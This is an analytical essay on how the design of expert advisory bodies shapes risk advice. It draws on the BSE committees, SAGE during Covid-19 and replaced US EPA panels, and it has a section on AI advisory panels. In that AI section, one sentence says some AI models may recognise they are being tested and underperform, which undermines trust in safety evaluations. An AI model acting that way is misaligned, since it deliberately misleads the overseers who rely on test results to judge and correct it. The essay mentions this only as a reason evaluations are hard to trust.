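# How the structure of expert advisory bodies shapes the quality of AI risk advice

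## What expert advisory bodies do, and where their design can change the advice

An expert advisory body is a panel, committee or institute that gives governments expert advice but does not make the decisions. Health ministries consult such bodies about vaccines, food agencies about pesticide residues, and environment ministries about air pollution and climate. In 1955 the United Nations General Assembly created UNSCEAR, a committee on the effects of atomic radiation. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the template for the many international panels that came after. Since the late 2010s, governments have also set up such bodies for artificial intelligence (AI).

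An expert advisory body has a sponsor, the government, department or international organisation that sets it up and receives its advice. The sponsor writes a mandate, which sets the question the body must answer and what it may not address. A secretariat, the staff who serve the body, prepares the papers, arranges the meetings and often drafts the text. Readers of the finished report mostly notice the experts' names and see much less of how the sponsor worded the question, how the experts became members, who wrote the first draft and what stayed unpublished. Each of these can change the advice even when everyone involved is honest.

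### From the question to the decision

In a hypothetical case, a ministry could ask twelve experts about a possible disaster. Eight of them privately put the chance of it happening in the next ten years at 1 percent, and the other four put it at 20 percent.

The wording of the question can strongly influence the advice. All twelve will truthfully answer no if asked whether the disaster is likely, and also if asked whether the ministry can safely rule it out. The mandate also excludes some questions altogether. UNSCEAR evaluates the sources and effects of radiation and leaves economics and the benefits of the technology to others, so nobody should expect it to weigh risks against benefits. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, complain that government-appointed bodies often have no authority to answer questions they were not asked,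 when the important question may be one that politicians have not noticed yet.

Membership selection covers who nominates, chooses, renews and removes the experts, and it can change a committee's estimate. In the twelve-member example, eight experts put the risk at 1 percent and four at 20 percent, so the median is 1 percent and the mean about 7. Replacing three of the eight with people who share the minority's view raises the median to 20 percent and the mean to 12. This can happen without anyone intending it. For *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (2018), Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen interviewed 35 senior staff of the World Health Organization (WHO) who had experience of running such committees. One described colleagues with "a club of people they relied on to come to meetings", which led to a single view. Another said that deadlines are short and the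 same names come to mind. Rules on conflicts of interest (financial, professional or personal ties that could bias an expert's judgement) can also distort the mix. If the four experts with the higher estimate are the ones with industry contracts, a strict rule excludes them and leaves a committee that agrees on 1 percent.

The secretariat gathers the papers that an advisory committee discusses. WHO staff also clarify mandates, write background documents, organise meetings and report the advice afterwards, and these tasks involve many small decisions. Suppose four members base an estimate of 20 percent on one unpublished study, but the secretariat has a sensible rule of circulating only peer-reviewed work. The members then spend two days discussing the evidence for an estimate of 1 percent. One WHO official told Gopinathan and colleagues that staff who know the subject find it hard to keep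 their own views out of the committee's report.

In the meeting, the members look for wording that all of them can sign, such as "unlikely." *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares three official scales for such words. On the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "unlikely" means 0 to 33 percent, which covers both groups' estimates. On the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) scale it means 10 to 33 percent, which covers the estimates of the four members but not the lower estimates of the eight. On NATO's scale it means 10 to 40 percent. Readers without the scale have to guess, and the studies behind EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found that people tend to read words for low probabilities as higher than the scale intends. Giving them the conversion table helped only a little.

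Drafters also have to choose how to summarize members' numerical estimates. If eight of twelve members estimate a risk at 1 percent and four estimate it at 20 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 7.3 percent, which no member estimated. The geometric mean, which some statisticians prefer for combining small probabilities, is 2.7 percent. The most faithful draft takes a sentence longer, because it reports how many members gave each estimate and explains their reasons.

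The summary the ministry receives can change its decision. Suppose a precaution costs 5 percent of the damage the disaster would do, and would prevent it entirely. A ministry that trusts all twelve experts equally should pay, because its expected loss without the precaution is about 7 percent of the damage. A ministry that has only the median should not pay, and one that has only the word "unlikely" cannot tell whether to pay. Equal weights would be wrong if the eight are the real specialists, which they may be. That possibility is an argument for printing both groups' estimates with their reasons, so that the ministry can do its own weighting.

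The genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences faced this choice in 1956, when it collected its members' individual estimates of how many children in later generations would be harmed by radiation. According to Calabrese, in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015), the estimates differed wildly, and the members withheld them because they feared that so much spread would undercut their recommendation. Calabrese calls this falsification. He is a persistent critic of the dose rule the panel recommended, and the ExxonMobil Foundation has funded his research on dose response, though he states that it did not fund this article. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) gives a milder account of scientists setting a maximum acceptable radiation dose, who valued both reaching agreement and reporting accurately how far they disagreed, and had to weigh one against the other.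 Panels are probably often tempted to hide disagreement. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a survey of specialists on two flame retardants, the researchers remark that expert opinion is often more diverse than consensus documents report.

Someone then approves the text. An official may ask for "unlikely on present evidence", or suggest moving the minority view to an annex, and can defend either change. WHO's good practice, as compiled by Gopinathan and colleagues, is to record divergent views with the reasons for them and to change nothing without the members' consent. Publication rules determine what the public sees (advice, evidence, minutes, dissent), when, and who may change or block it. A ministry that publishes the summary but withholds the annex says nothing false, but people outside the ministry see only "unlikely" and not the minority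 view.

Keeping experts' names secret can be well intentioned. WHO withheld the names of the experts who advised it on the 2009 influenza pandemic, and its director-general said this was to shield them from commercial and other influences. The *British Medical Journal* criticized the lack of disclosure. A later review found no evidence of commercial influence but still recommended that WHO disclose who such experts are and what ties they have.

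### Quality, uptake and trust

The quality of advice is separate from its uptake. Quality is how accurate, complete and timely the advice is, and how candid it is about uncertainty and disagreement. Uptake is how much the sponsor, such as a ministry, uses the advice in its decisions.

Policymakers often don't act on good advice. A WHO official described a 2011 review of the International Health Regulations, the rules on cross-border disease outbreaks, as technically excellent, but said that nobody had discussed its recommendations with policymakers beforehand and that they didn't get the political attention they needed. Gottstein and Matz list more everyday reasons: the measure is unpopular and an election is near, the opposition has already adopted the idea, or the advice arrives at the wrong time or reaches the wrong office. They also blame experts for ignoring side effects that politicians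 have to care about. Governments may adopt bad advice because it agrees with what they already planned, so high uptake is weak evidence of quality. A WHO interviewee admitted that the organisation sometimes convenes a committee for "political cover".

The best-known account of what makes advice usable comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and its journal companion, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They studied water management, fisheries, El Niño forecasting and agricultural research, and concluded that information must be credible, salient and legitimate to its intended users. It is credible if they think it scientifically plausible and technically adequate, salient if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time for it, and legitimate if they regard the process as fair, unbiased and attentive to their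 interests and concerns. Advice that falls well below the threshold on any one of these usually fails, however well it does on the others.

Making advice more relevant, credible or legitimate can weaken another of these qualities. Including government officials makes the questions more relevant, but outsiders start to suspect that politics has influenced the answers. Excluding them makes the science look less political, but the body may then address a question that nobody in government has. If membership is widened so that more parties feel heard, the new members may reframe the issue until the advice no longer helps its original audience.

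Credibility also differs from quality, because it is an audience's judgement and an audience can disbelieve accurate advice. Cash and colleagues point out that people who dislike an assessment's implications will seize on any uncertainty or disagreement to discredit it. If the twelve experts publish their eight-to-four split, they improve the advice but may well make it less credible. Calabrese attributes this reasoning to the 1956 panel.

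### Five kinds of independence

An advisory body is independent if neither its sponsor nor interested companies direct it. It can be independent in one respect and not in another, so sponsors who call their advisory bodies independent and critics who disagree are often both partly right.

Who appoints an advisory body's experts and who funds its work can both affect its advice. Gottstein and Matz criticize the way governments appoint their own representatives to expert bodies under environmental treaties, because those representatives may not feel free to depart from the official line. They would prefer that research institutions nominate candidates and governments choose among them. UNSCEAR draws on the regular United Nations budget, whereas IPBES, the international biodiversity panel, has to keep raising funds, which Velasco and colleagues warn may influence its priorities. Some WHO staff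 worried about donors who fund both a guideline and a trial that bears on it. WHO does not pay its experts, which staff see as a safeguard, but unpaid experts need an employer, who may also have views on the subject.

Staff probably deserve more attention than they get. A secretariat made up of the sponsor's own officials understands the politics, which helps make the advice relevant to the sponsor's needs, but those officials also depend on the sponsor for their next job. The main concern is whom the drafter answers to on the content of the text. A body has independence of agenda if it can take up questions the sponsor did not ask, and independence of publication if it can release its answers without permission.

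Adding these up into a score would be a mistake. A committee of outspoken professors is not much use as an independent voice if a minister must sign off its report before publication, and a committee of civil servants that must publish its advice and minutes within a week might do better.

### What is different about AI

AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own products. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly in February 2026, reported that July that companies largely design the safety tests for their own frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Private firms produced 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. The missing study in the example of the twelve experts was bad luck, but a secretariat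 gathering papers on AI should normally expect such gaps. Some governments now test models themselves through AI safety institutes, but the panel found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up. The tests are also getting harder to trust, because some models may recognise that they are being tested and could perform below their ability.

The panel lists engineering talent, computing power and data among the resources concentrated in a handful of firms. Many of those who know most about frontier models therefore work for the developers or receive money from them. A strict conflict-of-interest rule leaves a committee of people with no inside knowledge of these models, while a lax one lets the firms judge their own work. WHO staff disagreed about how serious this dilemma is in medicine. One feared that rigid rules would leave only people "completely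 out of the business", while another insisted that unconflicted experts can be found by looking harder. Looking harder seems less likely to work for frontier AI, where the knowledge itself is a trade secret.

AI advances faster than committees work. Velasco and colleagues say that UNSCEAR can be slow to respond to emerging issues, and argue that AI needs shorter reporting cycles than traditional panels have had. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report by 1 July, which is very quick for a body of this kind. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

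The panel calls the resulting bind the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act. Accuracy and timeliness are both part of the quality of advice, but here they conflict. An advisory body can report early on thin evidence and risk being wrong, or wait and give accurate advice about models that are no longer in use.

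The dilemma also makes "no evidence of harm" harder to interpret, because it could mean that researchers looked and found nothing or that nobody has looked. Experts who want documented harm before they raise an estimate will put the risk near 1 percent, while experts who extrapolate from a trend may put it near 20 percent. However, someone could use the dilemma to justify acting on almost anything, and rules based on thin evidence can lock in mistakes. The sponsor has to judge how much evidence is enough, based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and the committee's job is to make clear which kind of "no evidence" it means.

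### How to tell whether a design mattered

People who design advisory bodies have little research to go on. Behdinan, Gunn and colleagues (2018) went through 1,895 systematic reviews for *An Overview of Systematic Reviews to Inform the Institutional Design of Scientific Advisory Committees* and found six that met their criteria. In *Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees*, Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues (2018) call knowledge of what makes these committees work "sparse and scattered". Governments do not assign committee designs at random, so the evidence has to come from comparing cases, and three comparisons are worth making.

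One way to see whether design affects advice is to compare two bodies that had the same evidence. If they reach different conclusions, the evidence cannot be the reason. Their design may be, although one body may simply have reasoned badly. Researchers should also check that the evidence really was the same, since each secretariat compiles its own, and that both bodies were answering the same question. If the questions differed, the difference in conclusions comes from the mandate, which is part of a body's design.

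Another comparison is between the same body before and after a change. In 2007 outside researchers found that WHO's guideline process lacked systematic methods for finding and weighing evidence, and WHO responded by creating a committee to review every guideline. Someone could compare guidelines from before and after that reform. But new studies appear, staff leave and politics shift over the same period, so it would be hard to tell how much of any difference came from the reform. Reforms also tend to follow scandals, so the earlier guidelines may be unusually bad, and some improvement would have come anyway.

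The last comparison is between a draft and the final text. It gives the cleanest view of the approval step, because the members, the evidence and the question all stay the same. But editors also correct errors, so judging whether a change made the text worse requires an outside check, such as the underlying studies or later events. The comparison also misses anything the members softened before drafting because they knew who would read it. It also requires a surviving draft or similar records. Calabrese could compare the 1956 panel's private estimates with its published report only because the members' letters and the meeting transcripts survived, and his article appeared 59 years after the report.

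## Two British committees served by government officials: BSE and Covid-19

The records needed to compare a committee's drafts with its final text seldom survive, but the chairs of two British public inquiries could read much of what officials and experts wrote to each other at the time. Lord Phillips, a judge, spent 30 months on the government's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) and reported in October 2000. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and her reports of July 2024 and November 2025 cover scientific advice before and during the pandemic. In both cases most of the experts came from universities and medicine, and civil servants ran the secretariat.

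### The Southwood Working Party

Officials acknowledged the first cases of BSE in November 1986. BSE belongs to the same family of fatal brain diseases as scrapie, which affects sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which affects people. Farmers were feeding cattle the rendered remains of sheep and other cattle, and scientists soon confirmed that contaminated feed spread the disease. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. There was no evidence that sheep with scrapie had ever given anyone CJD, but van Zwanenberg and Millstone explain in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000* why this was only weak reassurance. Nobody could be sure that BSE came from scrapie, and experiments had shown that once a strain of scrapie jumps to a new species, researchers cannot predict which species it will infect next.

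The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) handled BSE, and the government expected it both to promote the food industry and to protect people from unsafe food. MAFF did not tell the Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, about BSE until March 1988, 17 months after first learning of it. It told him then because ministers wanted his support for their decision to leave visibly sick cattle in the food supply. Acheson insisted on a committee of experts, which became the Southwood Working Party.

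Acheson secretly chose Sir Richard Southwood, professor of zoology at Oxford, as chairman, according to Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*. In July 1988 a junior minister named the other members in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, *bovine spongiform encephalopathy*). They were the virologist Anthony Epstein, the neurologist Sir John Walton, and W. B. Martin, the former director of an animal disease research association. None of the four was best known for work on the family of diseases that includes BSE. They had a very broad mandate to advise on the implications of BSE "and matters relevant thereto". Officials from the agriculture and health departments acted as secretaries and did much of the drafting, and MAFF's epidemiologist supplied most of the data on the outbreak.

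Southwood later testified that MAFF's top official, Sir Derek Andrews, had told him he hoped the group's recommendations would not raise public spending. Andrews disputed this, as Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reported. If Andrews did say this, the members initially ignored it. At their first meeting, on 20 June 1988, they insisted that sick cattle be removed from the food chain and that the government compensate farmers. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, had refused to do this in February, partly because he could not see what savings would pay for it. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone put the cost of compensation for the cases recorded up to then at about £1.5 million.

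The committee overruled the minister but agreed with MAFF's senior officials, who had recommended slaughter with compensation in February.

The members were more hesitant to propose measures for cattle that were infected but looked healthy, which no test could identify while they were alive. A ban on eating the brains of all cattle would have removed much of the danger. Southwood told *New Scientist* in 1996 that the group had considered this "a no-goer", because MAFF already thought the group's proposals "pretty revolutionary". Because the group ruled out the idea itself, no official had to strike it from a draft, and comparing drafts would not have revealed it.

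The government banned brains and certain other offal from human food in November 1989, nine months after the working party reported. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone trace the decision to the pet food trade. One of the government's expert advisers told officials in confidence that, as a private consultant to pet food makers, he had advised them to stop using cattle offal. The pet food and meat products industries then told MAFF that they would drop it anyway, and ministers did not want the industry to upstage them. This complicates the case for strict rules on conflicts of interest, since the adviser's commercial tie helped bring about a safety measure. By one estimate, people in Britain ate about 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period between mid-1988 and the end of 1989.

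In its February 1989 report, the working party thought it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health", but added that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". Over the next seven years ministers and officials repeatedly cited the first judgement and mostly left out the second. Phillips found that they had presented a provisional opinion as if it were a scientific certainty.

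The omission changed the advice a great deal. Suppose "most unlikely" meant a 1 percent chance that BSE could infect people, and that 100,000 people would die if it could. The expected number of deaths would be 1,000, enough to justify substantial spending on precautions. A reader who sees only "most unlikely" has no reason to spend anything. These figures are invented, but their scale is plausible. As late as 1999, one leading researcher thought that between a hundred and a million people might eventually fall ill.

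### SEAC

In 1990 the government set up a standing successor, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), to advise both departments. The virologist David Tyrrell chaired it until 1995. SEAC had the kind of specialists that Southwood's group lacked. The members listed in Hansard (1996) include a consultant on scrapie, an epidemiologist, a doctor who worked on communicable disease and a former director of MAFF's own Central Veterinary Laboratory.

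Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that MAFF always kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, the established national body for tracking new diseases, out of BSE policy. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales recalled that this was because involving it would have amounted to admitting that people might be at risk. One MAFF official told the Phillips inquiry that much depended on "setting up the Committee, who is on it". He said that the ministry turned to outside bodies to give its public statements credibility and then relied on what they found.

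MAFF also supplied most of the staff. SEAC's *Minutes of 44th meeting* (1997) list a secretariat of five, four from MAFF and one from the Department of Health, for a meeting held on MAFF's premises. The surviving copy is a draft that still lacks one scientist's comments on three paragraphs. It is ordinary practice for officials to write the minutes and for the experts to correct them.

Sometimes the departments' amendments weakened the advice instead. In 1990 SEAC drafted a paper on the safety of beef for the Chief Medical Officer. The members wrote that the offal ban did not cover some edible offal in which tests had occasionally found low levels of infection, and that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee that beef was safe. Both departments were then invited to suggest amendments. The MAFF official who sent the paper on to ministers told them that "the most potentially inflammatory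 pieces of drafting" had been removed, and these included both statements. Both were true, so removing them left the Chief Medical Officer with a less complete account of the risk.

SEAC had told policymakers in May 1990 that nobody could justifiably state that there was no risk to humans. On 7 June the agriculture minister assured MPs that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that the scientific evidence for this was clear. SEAC members nevertheless endorsed beef in public that year. Farmers Weekly's *Government misled scientists over BSE controls* (1998) reported that Tyrrell told the Phillips inquiry they did so because they believed the ban was keeping high-risk material out of food. They did not realise until 1995 how often slaughterhouses ignored it. Unannounced visits that year found 48 percent of slaughterhouses breaking the rules. Farmers Weekly's *Scientists pressured to proclaim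 British beef safe* (1998) summarised testimony in which Tyrrell also spoke of a "falsely reassuring picture". A committee with no inspectors of its own has to rely on its sponsor to report how well the sponsor's rules are working.

Meanwhile the reason for optimism was weakening. From 1990 researchers found that domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, could catch BSE from food, so BSE was not behaving like scrapie. In 1995 doctors began finding a new form of CJD, now called variant CJD, in unusually young people. SEAC concluded that exposure to BSE was the most probable cause, and the government announced this to Parliament on 20 March 1996. Variant CJD has killed 178 people in Britain.

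### What Phillips found, and where his critics disagree

Phillips found that ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote, were preoccupied with preventing panic, and so gave out information in a way "whose object was sedation". He did not think the government had lied, and he thought most of the policy decisions were right, although often late and badly enforced.

He held that an advisory body should not "water down" its assessment of a risk for fear of alarming people, and found that this had happened repeatedly, according to The Independent. He also thought departments should keep enough expertise of their own to question the advice they get. Ministers should not normally ask a committee which option to take when the choice depends on weighing matters outside its members' expertise, such as the cost to farmers.

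Van Zwanenberg and Millstone largely accept the facts Phillips established but reject his interpretation. Phillips concluded that MAFF did not favour farmers at the expense of consumers, which they find hard to reconcile with his own evidence. They argue that the ministry covertly put agricultural sales ahead of public health and chose its experts accordingly. They also blame the scientists for letting their advice mix scientific and political judgement while ministers presented it to the public as pure science.

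In *Politics of expert advice*, Millstone and van Zwanenberg (2001) are particularly critical of the Southwood group. They argue that officials used it, partly on purpose, to give "spurious scientific legitimation" to decisions that ministers, other departments, the meat industry or the public might have resisted. That fits the committee's first meeting, in June 1988, which got officials the slaughter policy that MacGregor had refused them. The policy was good, but officials should have won it on its merits, in an argument for which the minister was answerable.

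The dispute over the officials' motives may not matter much for the design of committees. The minister receives the same paper whether an official removes alarming sentences cynically or because he sincerely believes the risk is remote. The dispute matters more for the remedy. If the officials were honest but too anxious about panic, better rules on candour might be enough. If the problem was the ministry's two jobs, the government had to split them, as it did when it created the Food Standards Agency.

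There is some evidence, but not much, that governments respond more cautiously to risks when separate institutions promote an industry and protect consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite a European research project on national responses to BSE, which found that countries where one institution did both, such as Ireland, were less cautious than countries that separated the two roles, such as Austria. But Ireland is a large beef exporter, so caution would have cost it more. And the US Department of Agriculture, which also promotes farming, decided in the mid-1970s to keep sheep and goats with scrapie out of human and animal food, partly because of a possible link to CJD. Britain had access to much the same science and did nothing similar.

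### SAGE in 2020

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the British government on Covid-19. It has no permanent members. The government convenes it for each emergency, and the chairs invite the people they think can help. In 2020 the chairs were Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England. The secretariat was in the Government Office for Science, which Vallance headed. Unlike MAFF, the office was not responsible for promoting an industry. The secretariat turned the government's questions into agendas, collected papers and wrote the minutes, which gave the group's agreed view and usually did not record who had argued what.

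In April 2020 newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had been attending SAGE with Ben Warner, another political adviser. Downing Street replied that they were not members and mostly listened. Scientists may trim their advice when the prime minister's adviser is in the room, although Southwood's group did so with no political adviser present. Any such trimming probably didn't delay the first lockdown, because Cummings, by his own account, was pressing for faster action from about the middle of March.

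At that time the public did not know who sat on SAGE or what it had discussed. Vallance told MPs that the government was withholding names on security advice. The government published a list of participants at the start of May 2020 and the first batch of minutes at the end of that month, more than two months after the lockdown of 23 March. By then Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which met in public.

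### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

Hallett's July 2024 report covers preparedness, so its criticism of advisers mainly concerns the years before 2020. She found that ministers received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it. The advisory groups lacked the freedom to express dissent, and "groupthink" often undermined their advice, according to The Independent. The shared assumption was that the next pandemic would be influenza. She recommended "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the plans and the evidence behind them, as described in The Independent's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report calls for ‘radical reform’ in pandemic planning* (2024). The Week's *‘Dominic Cummings was right’* summarised an earlier cross-party report in which MPs also complained of groupthink. They thought it had made ministers, scientists and officials slow to consider what other countries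 were already doing.

Her November 2025 report covers decisions during the pandemic, and it is less critical of SAGE than its headlines suggest. SAGE worked fast and gave high-quality advice, according to the Inquiry's summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). But nobody had a systematic way of making sure the group covered enough scientific fields. The chairs and staff recruited through existing networks and relied on people who could take time off from their normal jobs. At first the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no clear route to SAGE's discussions. The UK government also told SAGE little about its overall objectives when it asked for advice.

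That last finding is odd because the committee's staff worked inside government, and the main reason to have such staff is that they know what the sponsor wants. The most likely explanation is that the government had not settled its objectives, so the secretariat had none to pass on. Without clear objectives, scientists cannot say which measures are worth taking. The same model would lead to different advice depending on whether the government aimed to keep infections within hospital capacity or as low as possible.

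Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) lists open recruitment to SAGE among the 19 recommendations in the November 2025 report. The Institute for Government pointed out that the Covid Taskforce, the civil servants who supported ministers' decisions, was also closed to outside voices. Better scientific advice would still have reached the prime minister through a small group of officials.

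Whether SAGE stifled dissent is harder to say. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that critics had misunderstood the word "consensus". According to the submission, SAGE's task was to distil the state of knowledge, including how certain it was and why, and many participants testified that the arguments were robust. I don't think minutes that give only an agreed view can settle this. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre made the same complaint about the groups that advised on preparedness, saying that nobody outside knows how much dissent there was in the meetings. Publishing who disagreed would answer that, but it could also make members more guarded, an effect researchers have measured in committees on interest rates and drugs.

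### The case for a secretariat of officials

Officials can get data faster than outsiders can. SAGE needed hospital admissions, test results and travel data within days, and the public bodies that held them would not have given them to a university team without weeks of legal work. Officials also know which decision is coming and on which day. They can turn a three-hour argument into two pages by the evening, which professors with full-time jobs don't have time to do.

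Government officials also help get a committee's advice adopted. The Southwood group met in June 1988, and by August the government was slaughtering sick cattle and compensating their owners. Independent SAGE, which worked outside government, had eminent members, published its papers and streamed its meetings, but ministers could ignore it without consequence. Governments could likewise ignore WHO's 2011 review of the International Health Regulations. Defenders of housing the UK's AI Security Institute within a government department can make much the same argument.

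But officials also have careers to protect and a minister to serve, and they see a paper before anyone else does. The BSE papers show how these pressures work without anyone giving an improper order. In September 1989 officials at a MAFF meeting recognised that mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from bones, might be dangerous. They saw that admitting this would make the planned offal ban look illogical, and the minutes record an agreement "not to raise it". In early 1990 the inspectors who enforced the rules in slaughterhouses proposed a cheap change, taking the meat off a cow's head before opening the skull. Ministers had qualms about the existing practice, but officials persuaded them to leave it alone because new rules would "fuel debate on BSE generally".

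The defence is therefore much stronger for staff at the Government Office for Science than for staff at MAFF. Alarming advice would have meant lost exports and compensation payments for MAFF, and its staff knew that. Staff at the Government Office for Science had less reason to prefer any particular answer about a virus. But they worked for the chief scientific adviser, who chaired the meetings and stood beside the prime minister at press conferences, so they had an interest in SAGE's reputation.

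### Secretariat control or scarce evidence?

Scarce evidence is the best excuse for both committees, and in part a good one.

In February 1989 nobody could have known whether BSE would infect people. A secretariat run by the Royal Society would have collected much the same papers, and the members would probably still have reached "most unlikely" by analogy with scrapie. They also stated the caveat in their published report. Given the evidence they had, their mistake was to leave infected but healthy-looking cattle in the food supply, and Southwood himself gave a political reason for it.

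After 1989 the lack of evidence is a weaker excuse, because MAFF, the sponsor, was partly responsible for it. Once the disease became notifiable, MAFF owned every infected cattle brain in the country, and it was very reluctant to share material even with senior American scientists. Feeding scrapie to cattle to see whether they developed BSE could have directly tested the comforting theory that BSE came from scrapie, but that experiment did not start until 1996. A random survey of slaughtered cattle would have shown how many infected animals people were eating. The laboratories existed and the cost was fairly low, but the only such survey up to 2001 took place in 1999, on cattle already barred from human food. Southwood blamed MAFF for "too much anxiety to keep research in-house" in his article, also headed *'Too secret...too late'*. A lack of evidence also does not explain the edited paper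 of 1990, from which officials removed things SEAC already knew.

The excuse is stronger for Covid-19. Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* reports the Inquiry's findings that containment had failed by 12 March 2020, but that the experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. The country was testing few people outside hospitals. On 16 March SAGE estimated that cases might be doubling every five to six days, but the true figure was probably nearer three. A week's delay multiplies infections by about 2.4 at the slower rate and by 5 at the faster one, so the error made waiting seem much less harmful than it was. Hallett estimated that delay led to about 23,000 deaths in the first wave, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025).

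A different secretariat probably would not have changed the estimate, but more outside reviewers might have. SAGE's papers were still secret, so epidemiologists outside the network could not check the doubling time or point out that Italy's figures implied a faster one. A committee with a civil service secretariat does not have to keep its papers secret or recruit through acquaintances. Recruiting through networks is quick in an emergency, but a government could recruit openly beforehand and keep a list of experts to call on.

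Other governments acted sooner on equally poor data. Denmark and Norway announced national shutdowns on 11 and 12 March, after hardly any deaths. Thin evidence therefore did not force anyone to wait, although we can infer little about their committees from this, since a government can act without its advisers' support. Britain's advisers were also making a judgement that was not strictly scientific. Hallett found that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. That may have been reasonable, but it was a view about how a country should behave, and ministers who spoke of "following the science" were partly following that view. BBC News reported that Vallance also admitted scientists had been wrong to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave over the summer.

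The closest thing to a controlled test of the secretariat's influence comes from SEAC after 1996. The chair had changed, and a review published in July 1997 led to a broader membership and new terms of reference, as the committee's chairman wrote in an annual report text enclosed with Kerr (1998), *Letter from Gaynor Kerr to Dr R G Will*. MAFF still supplied four of the five secretariat staff in September 1997. Within months SEAC had to advise on whether it was safe to eat beef on the bone. It set out several options with their likely consequences and told ministers that the choice was theirs, which is close to what Phillips would recommend three years later. There had also been a change of government and a national scandal, and after March 1996 no official would have wanted to be caught removing a warning. Still, MAFF staff served both the committee whose warnings disappeared in 1990 and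 the one that set out the options in 1997.

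## American panels whose members were replaced

The United States offers closer comparisons than SEAC for judging the effect of changing a committee's members. Since 2017, the US government has several times dismissed or bypassed the established experts on a subject and chosen others. Each time, experts outside the new panel published their own answer to much the same question.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

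Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, when the number of advisory committees had grown and outsiders often could not tell what they did. The Act covers most groups that a federal agency sets up to get advice from people outside government, including committees on AI. Each committee needs a written charter, which the agency must renew every two years. With some exceptions, committees must announce their meetings in advance, hold them in public, and let anyone read their minutes and working papers. The agency must keep the membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and guard against undue influence from special interests and from whoever makes the appointments.

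A committee's balance is much harder to check than whether it announced a meeting, because the Act doesn't list the points of view that count. The Act also sets no penalty for leaving one out. People who think a committee is lopsided have to sue under the general law on agency decisions, and some judges won't hear these cases. In 2008 the federal appeals court in San Francisco declined to judge the balance of several trade committees, saying the Act gave it no standard to apply. The appeals court in Boston decided in 2020 that judges can review balance, but accepted that an agency may balance a committee in many different ways.

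Agencies write some of the detailed rules themselves and can also remove them. Federal judge Murphy (2026) notes in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that federal regulations used to require every committee to have a plan for balancing its membership. The government dropped that requirement in December 2025, while he was hearing a case about balance.

### Two panels on soot

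Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across. They come mostly from burning fuel and wood, and they lodge deep in the lungs. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost in setting them. In 2012 EPA set the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and the daily limit was 35.

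The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) reviews the evidence and advises EPA on air pollution limits. Its seven members cannot cover every field involved, from toxicology to air monitoring, so EPA used to add a specialist panel for each pollutant. EPA formed the panel for fine particles in November 2015.

In October 2017 the head of EPA, Scott Pruitt, barred anyone holding an EPA grant from the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in such grants over three years, and that people who depend on the agency for money are not independent of it. A researcher who hopes for another grant does have some reason not to annoy the agency. But EPA pays for much of the country's research on air pollution, so the ban excluded many of the people who knew most about it, while still allowing consultants to the companies that EPA regulates.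 Federal courts ruled against the ban in 2020, and EPA then dropped it.

Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, went further on 10 October 2018, disbanding the specialist panel and leaving the review to CASAC, to which he had just appointed five new members. The former panel members said in a letter to the committee, *CASAC Review of EPA’s Integrated Science Assessment (ISA) for Particulate Matter* (2018), that they had learned of this from a press release. The agency wanted to finish the review by the end of 2020 and presented the change as streamlining. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, EPA never explained why it had disbanded the panel.

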